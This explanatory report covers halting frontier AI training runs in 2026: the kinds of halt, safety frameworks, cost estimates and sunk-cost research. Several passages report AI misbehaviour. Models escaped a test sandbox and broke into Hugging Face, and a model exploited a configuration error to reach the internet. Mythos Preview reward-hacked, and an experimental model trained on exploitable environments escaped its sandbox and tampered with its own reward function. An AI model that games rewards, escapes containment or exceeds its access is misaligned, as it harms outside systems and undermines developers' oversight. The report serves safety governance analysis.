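# Halting a frontier AI training run: what it costs, what discourages it and who can decide it

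## What a training run is and what it means to halt one

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Companies train such a model with a very large computing job that adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts text and completes tasks well. A training run is one continuous job of this kind on a large cluster of chips. It can last for months, and a developer may end it early for ordinary reasons, such as failing hardware or a model that has stopped improving.

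In 2026, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, stopped or postponed training for safety and security reasons in August and again in September. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so at least three times between February and November. Such decisions are hard because the company has usually spent a great deal on the run already, and its competitors keep training while it waits. The effect of a halt depends on which part of the work it stops.

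### Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the experiments around them

In pretraining, the first stage, the model begins with random weights and receives a huge body of text, cut into short fragments called tokens. At each step the model predicts the next token, and the training software measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to make the same error less likely. Over trillions of tokens, this gives the model most of its general knowledge. The chips share the work and constantly exchange results, so the cluster runs much like a single machine. OpenAI's largest training run up to that point, which produced GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, used more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

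A pretrained model can continue a text but is still poor at following instructions or completing long tasks. Developers use reinforcement learning (RL) to improve these abilities. They build many environments, each with a task, the tools for attempting it and a grader that scores the result. The model makes many attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely.

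The two stages carry different risks. During pretraining the model only predicts text, but during RL it runs code, calls tools and may have some connection to a network. For this reason, OpenAI had counted its frontier RL runs among its highest-risk work, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). RL can also teach misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), environments in which a model can cheat, or which it cannot solve without cheating, contribute disproportionately to such behaviour. When Anthropic reviewed its environments in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for these faults or for simpler ones such as broken tasks.

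A developer also conducts many smaller runs to try out data, environments and safeguards before using them in the main run, as well as evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves. All this can continue when the main run stops. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned RL runs on hold while smaller-scale training and evaluations went ahead. OpenAI restarted its large run on August 28 but continued to hold back some small experimental runs, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

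A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights and training state that the training software saves at intervals during a run. The developer can resume the run from any checkpoint it has kept, so stopping the run loses only the work done since the last one.

### Four kinds of halt

A halt is any deliberate stop, and it can take four forms. In a pause, the developer stops a run under way and intends to resume it, as OpenAI did in August when it suspended RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. In a hold, the developer does not start a planned run until it has met certain conditions. For example, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model until at least January.

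In a rollback, the developer returns to an earlier checkpoint and trains again from there. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it undid three days of RL on a model called Mythos Preview. In an abandonment, the developer stops training the model for good. No public case from 2026 clearly fits this description, but this is weak evidence that no developer abandoned a run, since a company would have little reason to announce it.

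Public statements do not use these words consistently. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, used "paused" for Anthropic's delay, although the run had not begun. In mid-August, OpenAI described its largest RL run as planned and on hold, but two weeks later it wrote that it had "restarted" a run "that was previously paused". The difference matters in practice because a paused pretraining run, unlike one on hold, has already produced weights that someone could steal or misuse.

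A halt may also cover only part of a run. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused the higher-risk RL environments for its unreleased models for several weeks, then resumed most RL while some environments waited for a manual review. OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume. Anthropic had also frozen all changes to its RL environments for about a month in April. Such a freeze stops engineers from adding or editing tasks, but does not by itself stop a model from training on the existing ones. To understand an announcement that a company has "paused training", one therefore needs to know which runs it stopped, and which environments within them.

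### Halting training and withholding a release

Withholding a release means declining to offer a trained model to customers. It differs from all four kinds of halt because training may be complete or may even continue. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported, for example, that OpenAI stopped the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra on September 28 after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Anthropic took both measures in November, pausing the general release of new frontier models and delaying the pretraining of its next one, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

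Withholding a model keeps it from customers, including any who would misuse it, but not from the developer's own staff and systems, and it does not protect the weights from theft. The incident that led to OpenAI's August pause happened in July, when two of its models escaped a closed testing environment during an internal test, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that OpenAI had not released one of the two models. Withholding that model from the public would therefore not have prevented the break-in.

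Halting a run does not affect models that already exist, but a developer can separately restrict internal use of those models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access to a model trained for long-running tasks after the model failed, in limited internal use, in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. Anthropic's November measures also included a restriction on internal use, a 14-day wait before the company uses a newly trained model in research on its successors.

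### What a frontier safety framework covers

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards, and on when work must stop. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and nine other companies had one by the end of 2025. A typical framework sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer commits to testing its models against the thresholds and to putting safeguards in place when a model reaches one. It also commits to stopping some work if the safeguards are not ready, but frameworks differ on which work must stop.

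*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve safety frameworks and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Only six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. Amazon, Naver and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but not development. The count is somewhat out of date, because in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training of models that exceeded its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

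Even a framework that sets a condition on development may do little to restrict most training. OpenAI's framework has two levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards against severe harm before OpenAI deploys it, but only "appropriate security controls" during development. At the Critical level, a model needs those safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Astra, which OpenAI placed at Critical on September 1, 2026, was the first model to reach that level, so the stricter requirement had not applied to any earlier model, including the two that broke into Hugging Face.

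The gap exists because the thresholds mostly describe what a malicious person could do with a model. A framework built on such thresholds naturally places its main check at the point when that person could first get access. That check comes too late for a model that causes harm during its own training or testing. It may also miss the problem altogether. After its models had broken into outside systems during evaluations, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

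Both companies have since argued for moving the checks earlier. OpenAI wrote in August that it needed to go beyond its current framework, with safeguards that span training and deployment. According to its *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI has also called for SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, to require monitoring during training and evaluation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November that developers assess the risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, as Diario TI reported in *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. These are only proposals, so a developer deciding about a run today has to work with its present framework.

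Public regulation has also had difficulty with the stages of training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, observed that laws then in preparation largely assumed more capable AI would come from bigger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to "reasoning" methods instead. Caputo's suggestion that pretraining might be reaching its limits looks weaker after OpenAI's largest run ever and Anthropic's plans for a new one. The warning about rules that cover only pretraining has held up better, because most of the halts of 2026 involved RL.

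### Findings that can prompt a halt

One possible trigger for a halt is a capability threshold. A model meets OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. In early August, on preliminary evidence that Astra met this threshold, OpenAI paused the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet satisfy stricter security controls. It confirmed the designation more than three weeks later. Capability tests take time, so a developer will often have to decide whether to act on a result that is only probable.

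Unsafe behaviour is a different kind of finding, and it can look trivial at first. Before the February rollback, Anthropic noticed Mythos Preview addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even when the task had never mentioned one. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Both were signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended.

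A later Anthropic experiment suggests why such oddities deserve attention. Anthropic trained a model on 80 real RL environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable, then put it through simulated security incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain it) and attack simulated infrastructure, and it would also tamper with its own reward function. The same model before this training misbehaved less, as did several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment deliberately concentrated bad environments, and another language model simulated the results of every action. It is good evidence that reward hacking can grow into something dangerous, but it gives little indication of how often that happens in an ordinary run.

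Developers do not always catch this behaviour in time. Anthropic detected reward hacking in an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, only late in training. In 2026 it found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer.

The remaining trigger is a security failure, a fault in the systems around the model. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI's September pause followed a configuration error that a research model used to gain limited internet access. The categories overlap in this case because the pause involved both a security fault and the model's own behavior. Repairing the configuration fixes the fault but does not explain why the model exploited it.

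A halt does not require a specific finding that something is wrong. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one led Anthropic to put its next pretraining run on hold. The company had decided that the next generation of models required better security and alignment than it had at the time.

Whatever the trigger, a company that is considering a halt has to settle several questions, roughly in this order:

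1. What would stopping cost, and how much of the money already spent could any choice still recover?
2. Did the company write down before the run what would make it stop, and does the finding meet that condition?
3. How large is its lead, and what will rivals and investors do while it waits?
4. Who has the right to order the halt, and who could prevent it in practice?
5. How quickly can staff get from an alert to a stopped job, and what else has to stop with it?
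6. Which checkpoints should the company keep, return to or delete?
7. What evidence would justify a restart, and who judges whether it is good enough?

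## Estimating what a halt costs

The cost of halting a training run is a different sum from the cost of the run. A company that pauses a run after spending $300 million on it can later resume from the latest checkpoint, and the $300 million is gone whether it pauses or not. The pause costs only the difference between stopping for a time and carrying on. That difference has five parts:

*cost of a halt = idle computing capacity + staff time + restart work + new safeguards + cost of delay*

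The cost of idle chips is the number of chips, times the hours the halt lasts, times the price of a chip-hour, less the value of any capacity the company can put to other work. Staff time covers the people who investigate and fix the problem. Restart work means getting the cluster running again and repeating any training lost since the last checkpoint. New safeguards count only if the company would not have added them anyway. The cost of delay is the profit the company loses because the finished model arrives later.

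The price of the whole run matters mainly when the company abandons the model or has to train it again. A company that abandons a model loses what the model would have earned but frees the computing capacity that the rest of the run would have used. Abandoning a $400 million run a quarter of the way through, for example, frees about $300 million of computing.

### What a frontier run costs

Developers seldom disclose what they spend on a run, so most public figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated costs in three ways, which together cover hardware, energy, cloud rental and staff. Its main measure is amortised cost, which includes hardware spending only in proportion to the share of the hardware's working life that the run uses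 up. By this measure, the cost of the largest runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. In a companion article, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), the researchers expected the largest models to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

Growth since then looks somewhat slower. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's database up to July 2026 and puts the cost of the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times that of GPT-4 in 2023. That is about a doubling each year, the bottom of Cottier and colleagues' range. But the estimates are very uncertain, and the chart ends before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

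Epoch AI, for example, estimated the cost of training GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, by multiplying three quantities: a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s (Nvidia's main AI chip of that period), a run of 90 to 165 days, and a cloud price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. It inferred the cluster's size partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. The geometric means of these ranges give a total of about $390 million, or $3.2 million a day. The total would be $130 million if all three quantities were at the low end and $1.2 billion if all were at the high end, though they are unlikely all to be off in the same direction.

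Outsiders who don't know the cluster or the dates can estimate the cost from the number of arithmetic operations that the training required. Denain and Wu (2026) used this method in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. They divided the number of operations by the number a chip performs in an hour at the speed it reaches in practice, which is a fraction of its peak, and multiplied the result by the hourly price. For example, a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 11 million chip-hours on chips that peak at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and work at a quarter of that speed. At $2 an hour, it costs $22 million. Denain and Wu assumed 15% to 35% of peak speed for pretraining but much less for RL, because RL consists largely of generating attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently. The same number of operations can therefore cost several times as much in RL.

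These figures cover only the final run that produces the released model, which is a small part of what a developer spends on research computing. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development (R&D) in 2024, and Denain and Wu attributed 9.6% of that to the final runs of released models. They found 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D computing when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The OpenAI figure is the least certain because it comes from press reports of documents that investors saw in September 2024, before the year was over, and because Epoch AI had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs over.

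The annual share understates how much of a company's research stops when its main run does. While GPT-4.5 was training, it used about $3.2 million of OpenAI's roughly $13.7 million a day in R&D computing. Stopping the run would have idled nearly a quarter of the company's research capacity, rather than the tenth that the annual share suggests. More than three-quarters would have kept running, so a halt that also covers experiments can cost several times as much as one that covers only the main run.

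Computing budgets have grown a lot since then. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected spending on R&D computing at about $9 billion for 2025. It also reported that the company committed about $50 billion to computing of all kinds for 2026, roughly triple its total computing budget for 2025. The split between experiments and final training runs may well have changed as budgets grew.

Astra's run used more than 100,000 chips. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the transaction price for renting an H100 in mid-October 2026. At $2.74 an hour, renting 100,000 H100s for four months, about the middle estimate for GPT-4.5's training time, would cost roughly $800 million. This figure illustrates the scale and is not an estimate for Astra, which may have used other chips for a different length of time.

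### Idle chips and the work that can replace the run

A cluster of 100,000 chips supplies 2.4 million chip-hours a day. At $2.74 per chip-hour, one fully idle day costs $6.6 million. Fourteen idle days, the length of OpenAI's August pause, would cost $92 million, or $28 million if the company found other work for 70% of the capacity.

The estimate depends heavily on the chip and on how its price is measured. EconoTimes also gives a median of $3.53 for H100s, based on advertised offers rather than completed rentals. For the B300, a newer and faster Nvidia chip, The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reported an index price of $7.19 in late November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gave a much higher implied rental price for the same chip, $10.85.

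| Chip and price measure | Price per chip-hour | One idle day | 14 idle days | 14 days, 70% reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, completed rentals (EconoTimes) | $2.74 | $6.6 million | $92 million | $28 million |
| H100, advertised rates (EconoTimes) | $3.53 | $8.5 million | $119 million | $36 million |
| B300, Liquid Compute index (The Business Times) | $7.19 | $17.3 million | $242 million | $72 million |
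| B300, implied price (EconoTimes) | $10.85 | $26.0 million | $365 million | $109 million |

*Cost of idling 100,000 chips, calculated from prices of October and November 2026.*

The B300 rows describe a much more powerful cluster, since a developer would need fewer B300s than H100s for the same run.

Large developers negotiate their own prices, which are usually private, but one published estimate offers a clue. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, asked three AI infrastructure experts to price the 3 million GPU-hours that OpenAI had spent investigating its July incident. They put the cost at $4 million if OpenAI used older Hopper chips such as the H100, and up to $15 million if it used newer Blackwell chips such as the B300. This implies a price between $1.33 and $5 per GPU-hour. At those prices, leaving 100,000 chips idle for 14 days would cost between $45 million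 and $168 million.

A developer that rents chips on a contract of several years pays the same whether or not it uses them, so a short pause may add nothing to its cash spending on chips. But the hourly price in the formula represents the value of what the chips could have done instead, and the market price is a better guide to that than the contract price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February 2026. Nvidia reported in November that customers renewing multi-year rentals of Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). A developer on an old contract may therefore lose more from idle chips than it pays to rent them.

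GPU rental prices also change quickly enough that any estimate soon goes out of date. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in October that rental prices had risen 35% for the H100 and 120% for the B200 since January. In November the B300 index fell 7% after new American export rules left Asian data centres with spare capacity to sell.

The 70% in the example is an assumption, and the true share depends on why the company halted. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI kept its smaller runs and customer products going in August and shifted resources towards safety. A large developer normally has plenty of other work for its chips. Epoch AI converted the power capacity of OpenAI's data centres into the equivalent of about 1.7 million chips, so a cluster of 100,000 would be about 6% of the total.

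Idle chips are harder to reuse after a security failure. Immediately after the July break-in, OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with possible internet access. That pause must also have stopped many of the RL experiments and evaluations that would normally have filled the idle chips. The September pause covered both RL and internal use of models, and both resumed on October 1, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*. A planned hold should allow more reuse, because staff can schedule other work before the chips come free.

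The freed capacity could also serve customers. Anthropic treats its computing capacity as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and its customers want more than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In the first half of 2026 the company earned $16.3 billion in revenue on $2.4 billion of serving costs, or nearly $7 for every dollar spent on serving. Additional capacity would surely earn less per dollar than this average, and some training hardware may suit customer traffic poorly. But a company this short of capacity could well earn more during a pause than it loses on the chips that stay idle. The cost of the halt would then come later, from the delay to its next model.

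Work done on reused capacity is rarely worth as much as the run it replaces, since the company presumably gave its chips to the most valuable job first. If it reuses 70% of the cluster for work worth half as much, it recovers 35% of the value rather than 70%, and the cost of the 14 days at $2.74 an hour rises from $28 million to $60 million. The value of the replacement work is a matter of judgement, and the research staff who want the run to continue will tend to set it low.

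### Staff time, restart work and new safeguards

Staff time is probably one of the smaller costs. If 300 researchers and engineers each cost the company $1 million a year in pay and shares, two weeks of their time costs about $12 million. The headcount and pay are illustrative guesses. As with chips on a long contract, the company would have paid these people anyway, so it loses the work they would otherwise have done. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI engineer, described this effect in August when he said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", as Forlini reported.

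Some workloads can stay idle for longer than the announced pause. When OpenAI reported its two-week pause on August 18, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for staff to move them into more secure environments. The company moved safety and alignment work first. A careful estimate would therefore count the idle time of each workload separately instead of using a single figure for the length of the halt. If technical problems then delayed the restart of a 100,000-chip run by two days, that would cost another $13 million at $2.74 per chip-hour.

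Unlike the other terms, new safeguards keep costing the company money after the run resumes. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output rather than adjusting its weights. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which use more compute.

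The 20% does not apply to all training, though it is easy to misread that way. Fortune described it as an additional burden on "aspects of training", while Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* used OpenAI's narrower base. Pretraining involves almost no inference of this kind, so monitoring should add little to it. RL is mostly inference, and the requirement covers all RL runs with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

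Suppose a 100,000-chip RL run uses 60% of its capacity to generate attempts. Monitoring then requires the equivalent of 12,000 more chips, or about $0.8 million a day at the October price. After 35 days the total exceeds the $28 million that the two-week pause cost in idle chips, and over a 90-day run it reaches $71 million. OpenAI notes that the overhead varies substantially between workloads, so the total for a particular run could be quite different.

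It is debatable how much of this expense should be attributed to the halt. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". If a company would have needed the monitoring anyway, a halt only makes it pay sooner, and attributing the full expense to the halt would overstate the cost of stopping.

Other safeguards have no published price. Since October, OpenAI has trained its most advanced models without internet access, using stored copies and simulations of web pages. The Vanguard USA reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said cutting AI data centres off from outside networks would carry heavy overhead, but the report gives no figure.

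### Delayed revenue

A halt can also delay the finished model's release and the revenue from it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which is about $127 million a day. If a new model would raise this by a fifth, a 14-day delay would hold back about $357 million of revenue. Anthropic kept 66% of its revenue in the first half of the year after serving costs, partner fees and marketing, so the delay would hold back about $236 million of profit.

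If customers buy the same amount two weeks later, the company loses only the use of the money for those two weeks, which is worth less than $1 million at an interest rate of 10% a year. If a tenth of the sales disappear for good, the loss is about $24 million, and if all of them do, it is the full $236 million. The cost of the same delay can therefore vary by a factor of over 200, depending on how many sales are lost for good.

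The truth for most companies is somewhere in between. A customer who signs a year's contract with a competitor is a lost sale, and the number who do so depends on what competitors release in the meantime. Part of the revenue is lost even if no customer leaves, because many of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, and a programmer who had to wait for the new model in October will not use twice as much of it in November. But most customers will keep paying for the old model, so the calculation counts only the extra fifth. A company that already sells all its capacity may lose even less, since a new model can then add revenue only through higher prices or cheaper serving.

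A less obvious loss for a fast-growing company is delayed revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second. If a halt delayed this growth by 14 days and the company never caught up, its revenue on any later date would be about 13% lower than without the halt, or $1.5 billion per quarter at the second-quarter level. This is an extreme case because it assumes that all growth comes from new models and continues at a pace few companies could sustain. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that growth had already slowed in the third quarter, though he expected it to pick up in the fourth.

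A halt can delay a model's release by less than the length of the halt. The model also has to pass safety tests and meet security requirements before release, and if those would have taken longer than the training, a short pause may not delay the release at all. Outsiders can seldom tell how long a delay a halt caused. On August 7, when OpenAI slowed development of Astra, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration of plans to delay the release. Astra came out in September, but OpenAI had given no clear release date beforehand, so outsiders can't measure the delay.

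The cost of delay and the cost of idle chips overlap, so their sum is an upper estimate. If a company later rents extra chips to catch up, it pays to replace the lost chip-hours but avoids some of the delay. If it accepts the later date instead, it loses revenue but its chip bill stays the same.

The totals for this example use the $2.74 price and include $12 million for staff and $13 million for a difficult restart, but exclude monitoring. If the company reuses 70% of its capacity at full value and its sales are only postponed, the 14-day halt costs about $54 million. If the cluster stands idle and the sales are lost, it costs about $350 million, roughly two-thirds of which is lost sales. A company that wants a better estimate should therefore spend more effort on predicting how its customers would react than on finding the exact price of a chip-hour.

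### What is known about the halts of 2026

No developer is known to have published the full cost of a halt. OpenAI came closest in August, when it wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no amount and did not separate the cost of the pause from that of the engineering work.

The only outside estimate in dollars is Forlini's, which puts the July investigation at $4 million to $15 million, with about $7 million as a likely figure. OpenAI used AI agents to search its records, including more than 7 billion logs. A cluster of 100,000 chips could supply the investigation's 3 million GPU-hours in 30 hours. The estimate leaves out staff, idle capacity, new safeguards and delay, so it cannot be used as the cost of the August pause. Forlini also pointed out that OpenAI could have drawn on its existing research budget, so the computing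 may not have been an extra expense.

The investigation might still have cost more than the price of its chip-hours. According to a report that Forlini cited, OpenAI sold computing to customers at a 70% margin in late 2025. At that margin, $7 million of computing would bring in about $23 million. OpenAI may not have lost any such sales if it had spare capacity at the time.

Even without OpenAI's own numbers, the cost can be roughly compared with spending on computing. If the August pause had idled 100,000 H100s completely for 14 days, the $92 million would have been about 0.2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI had committed to computing for the year. It would be about 1% of Anthropic's smaller bill of $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. So either OpenAI's pause affected far more computing than one such cluster, or the "great cost" was mostly engineering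 and lost research time. OpenAI mentioned delays as well as cost, which fits the second explanation better but does not settle the matter.

A developer could use its own records to estimate what a halt costs. Its contracts give the price of a chip-hour, and its scheduling software can record which chips stood idle, for how long, and what ran on the others. It could therefore work out most of the formula before a run begins and correct it after a halt. The only important quantity it cannot look up is the share of sales that it would permanently lose to a delay.

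## Setting a stopping rule and ignoring money already spent

A company that has estimated the cost of a halt can compare stopping with carrying on. The comparison should cover only what happens from now on. Chip Heath (1995), a decision researcher at the University of Chicago, set out the usual economic principle: weigh future costs against future benefits, and ignore past costs, which are "sunk" because no choice can recover them. By this principle, a company should continue a training run if

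*value of the finished model − remaining cost − expected harm > value of halting*

Expected harm is the probability of a harm that halting would prevent, multiplied by the size of that harm. The value of halting is what the latest checkpoint is still worth to the company, minus the costs of the halt itself, such as restart work. If the remaining cost already includes the price of chip time, the company should not count the freed chips again as a benefit of halting.

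Suppose a company has spent $400 million of a planned $500 million on a model and would recover nothing by halting. A rival then releases a better and cheaper model, so the company's own model will be worth only $90 million when finished. The company should stop, because spending the remaining $100 million would lose it another $10 million. If the finished model were instead worth $300 million and added no serious risk, the company should spend the $100 million and finish. It would then lose $200 million on the whole project, compared with $400 million if it stopped.

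A serious risk can make halting the better choice. If a company would gain $200 million from finishing the run, a 1% chance of a $10 billion harm leaves the run worth continuing, because the expected harm is $100 million. At a 3% chance, the expected harm is $300 million, and the company should halt.

### Why a nearly finished run can look attractive

Being close to completion can be a good reason to continue a run, because the company has less left to pay for the same finished model. The table shows the $500 million run at each stage, assuming that the finished model will be worth $300 million and, again, that halting is worth nothing.

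| Share of run completed | Remaining cost | Gain from finishing | Chance of a $10 billion harm that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $500 million | −$200 million | Not worth starting |
| 50% | $250 million | $50 million | 0.5% |
| 80% | $100 million | $200 million | 2% |
| 95% | $25 million | $275 million | 2.75% |

The company would not have started this run had it known then what it knows now, but at the halfway point it is right to finish. A manager can check whether past spending is influencing the decision by imagining that someone else had paid for the run so far and handed over the checkpoint for free. If the company would still pay to finish the model, the money already spent is not its reason for continuing.

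Two assumptions in the table favour finishing the run. The first is that an unfinished model is worthless, but a checkpoint from late in a run may be nearly as useful as the final model. If the company could sell the 80% checkpoint for $230 million, the last $100 million of training would add only $70 million of value. The second is that the danger stays constant, but a model usually becomes more capable as training proceeds, so the chance of serious harm may rise as the remaining cost falls.

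### Evidence that people count money already spent

The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue something because of what one has already put into it. The best-known experiments are in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985), which asked students to imagine running an airline that had put $10 million into developing a plane invisible to radar. When the project was 90% complete, a competitor began selling a faster and far more economical plane. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last 10% of the research funds to finish their own plane. In another version, no money had been spent yet and an employee suggested developing the plane for $1 million. Only 10 of 60 students agreed.

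Some of that gap may reflect a sensible preference for a project that costs little to finish. A student might think that $1 million buys a better plane when $9 million of work is already in it. Arkes and Blumer tried to rule this out by raising the price of the employee's proposal to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. But that change also made the project ten times as expensive. No version offered a $10 million plane for $1 million without the earlier spending, so the experiment can't completely separate the two explanations.

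A follow-up experiment is more worrying for a stopping rule, because it suggests that having spent money on a project makes people more optimistic about it. Students who had already "spent" the money put the plane's chance of financial success at 41 out of 100 on average, compared with 34 for those who had not. The forward-looking rule depends on an estimate of the finished model's value, which often comes from the people who have been spending the money. If the same proportional inflation applied to the $90 million model in the earlier example, its team would value it at about $109 million and, applying the rule correctly to that biased estimate, would finish it.

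The effect looks smaller when people spend real money. Arkes and Blumer also sold season tickets to a university theatre, randomly charging buyers either the full $15 or $2 or $7 less. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. The difference disappeared in the second half. Each group had fewer than 20 people. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski (2025) also point out in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* that a higher price may have suggested better plays.

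Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues avoided that problem in their own online experiment by telling all 1,806 participants the possible prices beforehand. Participants paid $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50 to enter a counting task that earned them money. Paying $2 more made them continue for only 1.1 minutes longer, in a task that lasted about 14 minutes on average. In a second experiment, on YouTube, the researchers varied how long viewers had to wait before skipping an advertisement. A longer wait had no significant overall effect on how much of the video they watched. The researchers also cite field experiments with water purification, mosquito nets and tutorials that found no effect.

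These experiments mostly concern whether people use something they have bought, whereas a halt concerns whether to keep funding an unfinished project. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014), a meta-analysis of 98 effect sizes, separated the two kinds of decision because mixing them had made the literature hard to interpret. The average effect was medium-sized, according to a later summary in *Harm to others reduces the sunk-cost effect* (Hamzagic, Derksen and colleagues, 2020), but it varied with many features of the situation.

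Results on projects are also mixed. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*, gave 821 Americans a hypothetical choice between projects and found that both money and time already invested influenced their choice. The result for time matters here because a research team may have put a year of work into a run that someone else paid for. By contrast, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found no ordinary sunk-cost bias when participants decided whether to invest in a project a second time. Beknazar-Yuzbashev's team interprets the 2020 results as a reverse effect, in which people who had paid more at first were less committed afterwards.

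### Responsibility for the original decision

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. Staw began the experimental study of it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), with 240 business students. In the exercise, an imaginary company gave $10 million to one of its two divisions. Some students chose the division themselves, while others learned that another financial officer had chosen it. All the students then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the divisions. They gave the most to the original division when it was failing and they had chosen it themselves.

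This result, which suggests that failure makes people invest more, has not held up well. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 400 people online and found that participants put less money into a failing division than into a successful one. Responsibility still made a difference. People who had chosen the failing division gave it $8.41 million of the $20 million, compared with $6.99 million from those who had inherited it. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists another attempt, by Białek and colleagues in 2021, which found no escalation among 365 participants.

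The evidence suggests that people tend to favour a project they chose and often give some weight to what they have already spent on it. It does not show that people keep putting more money into every troubled project.

None of these experiments tested AI developers. The participants were mostly students and online workers deciding alone about imaginary or very small sums, whereas a developer has specialists, internal reviews and hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. Expertise might reduce the effect, but studying economics did not in an experiment by Arkes and Blumer. They asked students to imagine they had paid for two ski trips, one for $100 and one for $50, and had to choose between them, though they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Of 61 economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester, 20 chose the $100 trip, compared with 22 of 61 psychology students who had never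 taken economics.

### When past spending is a good reason to continue

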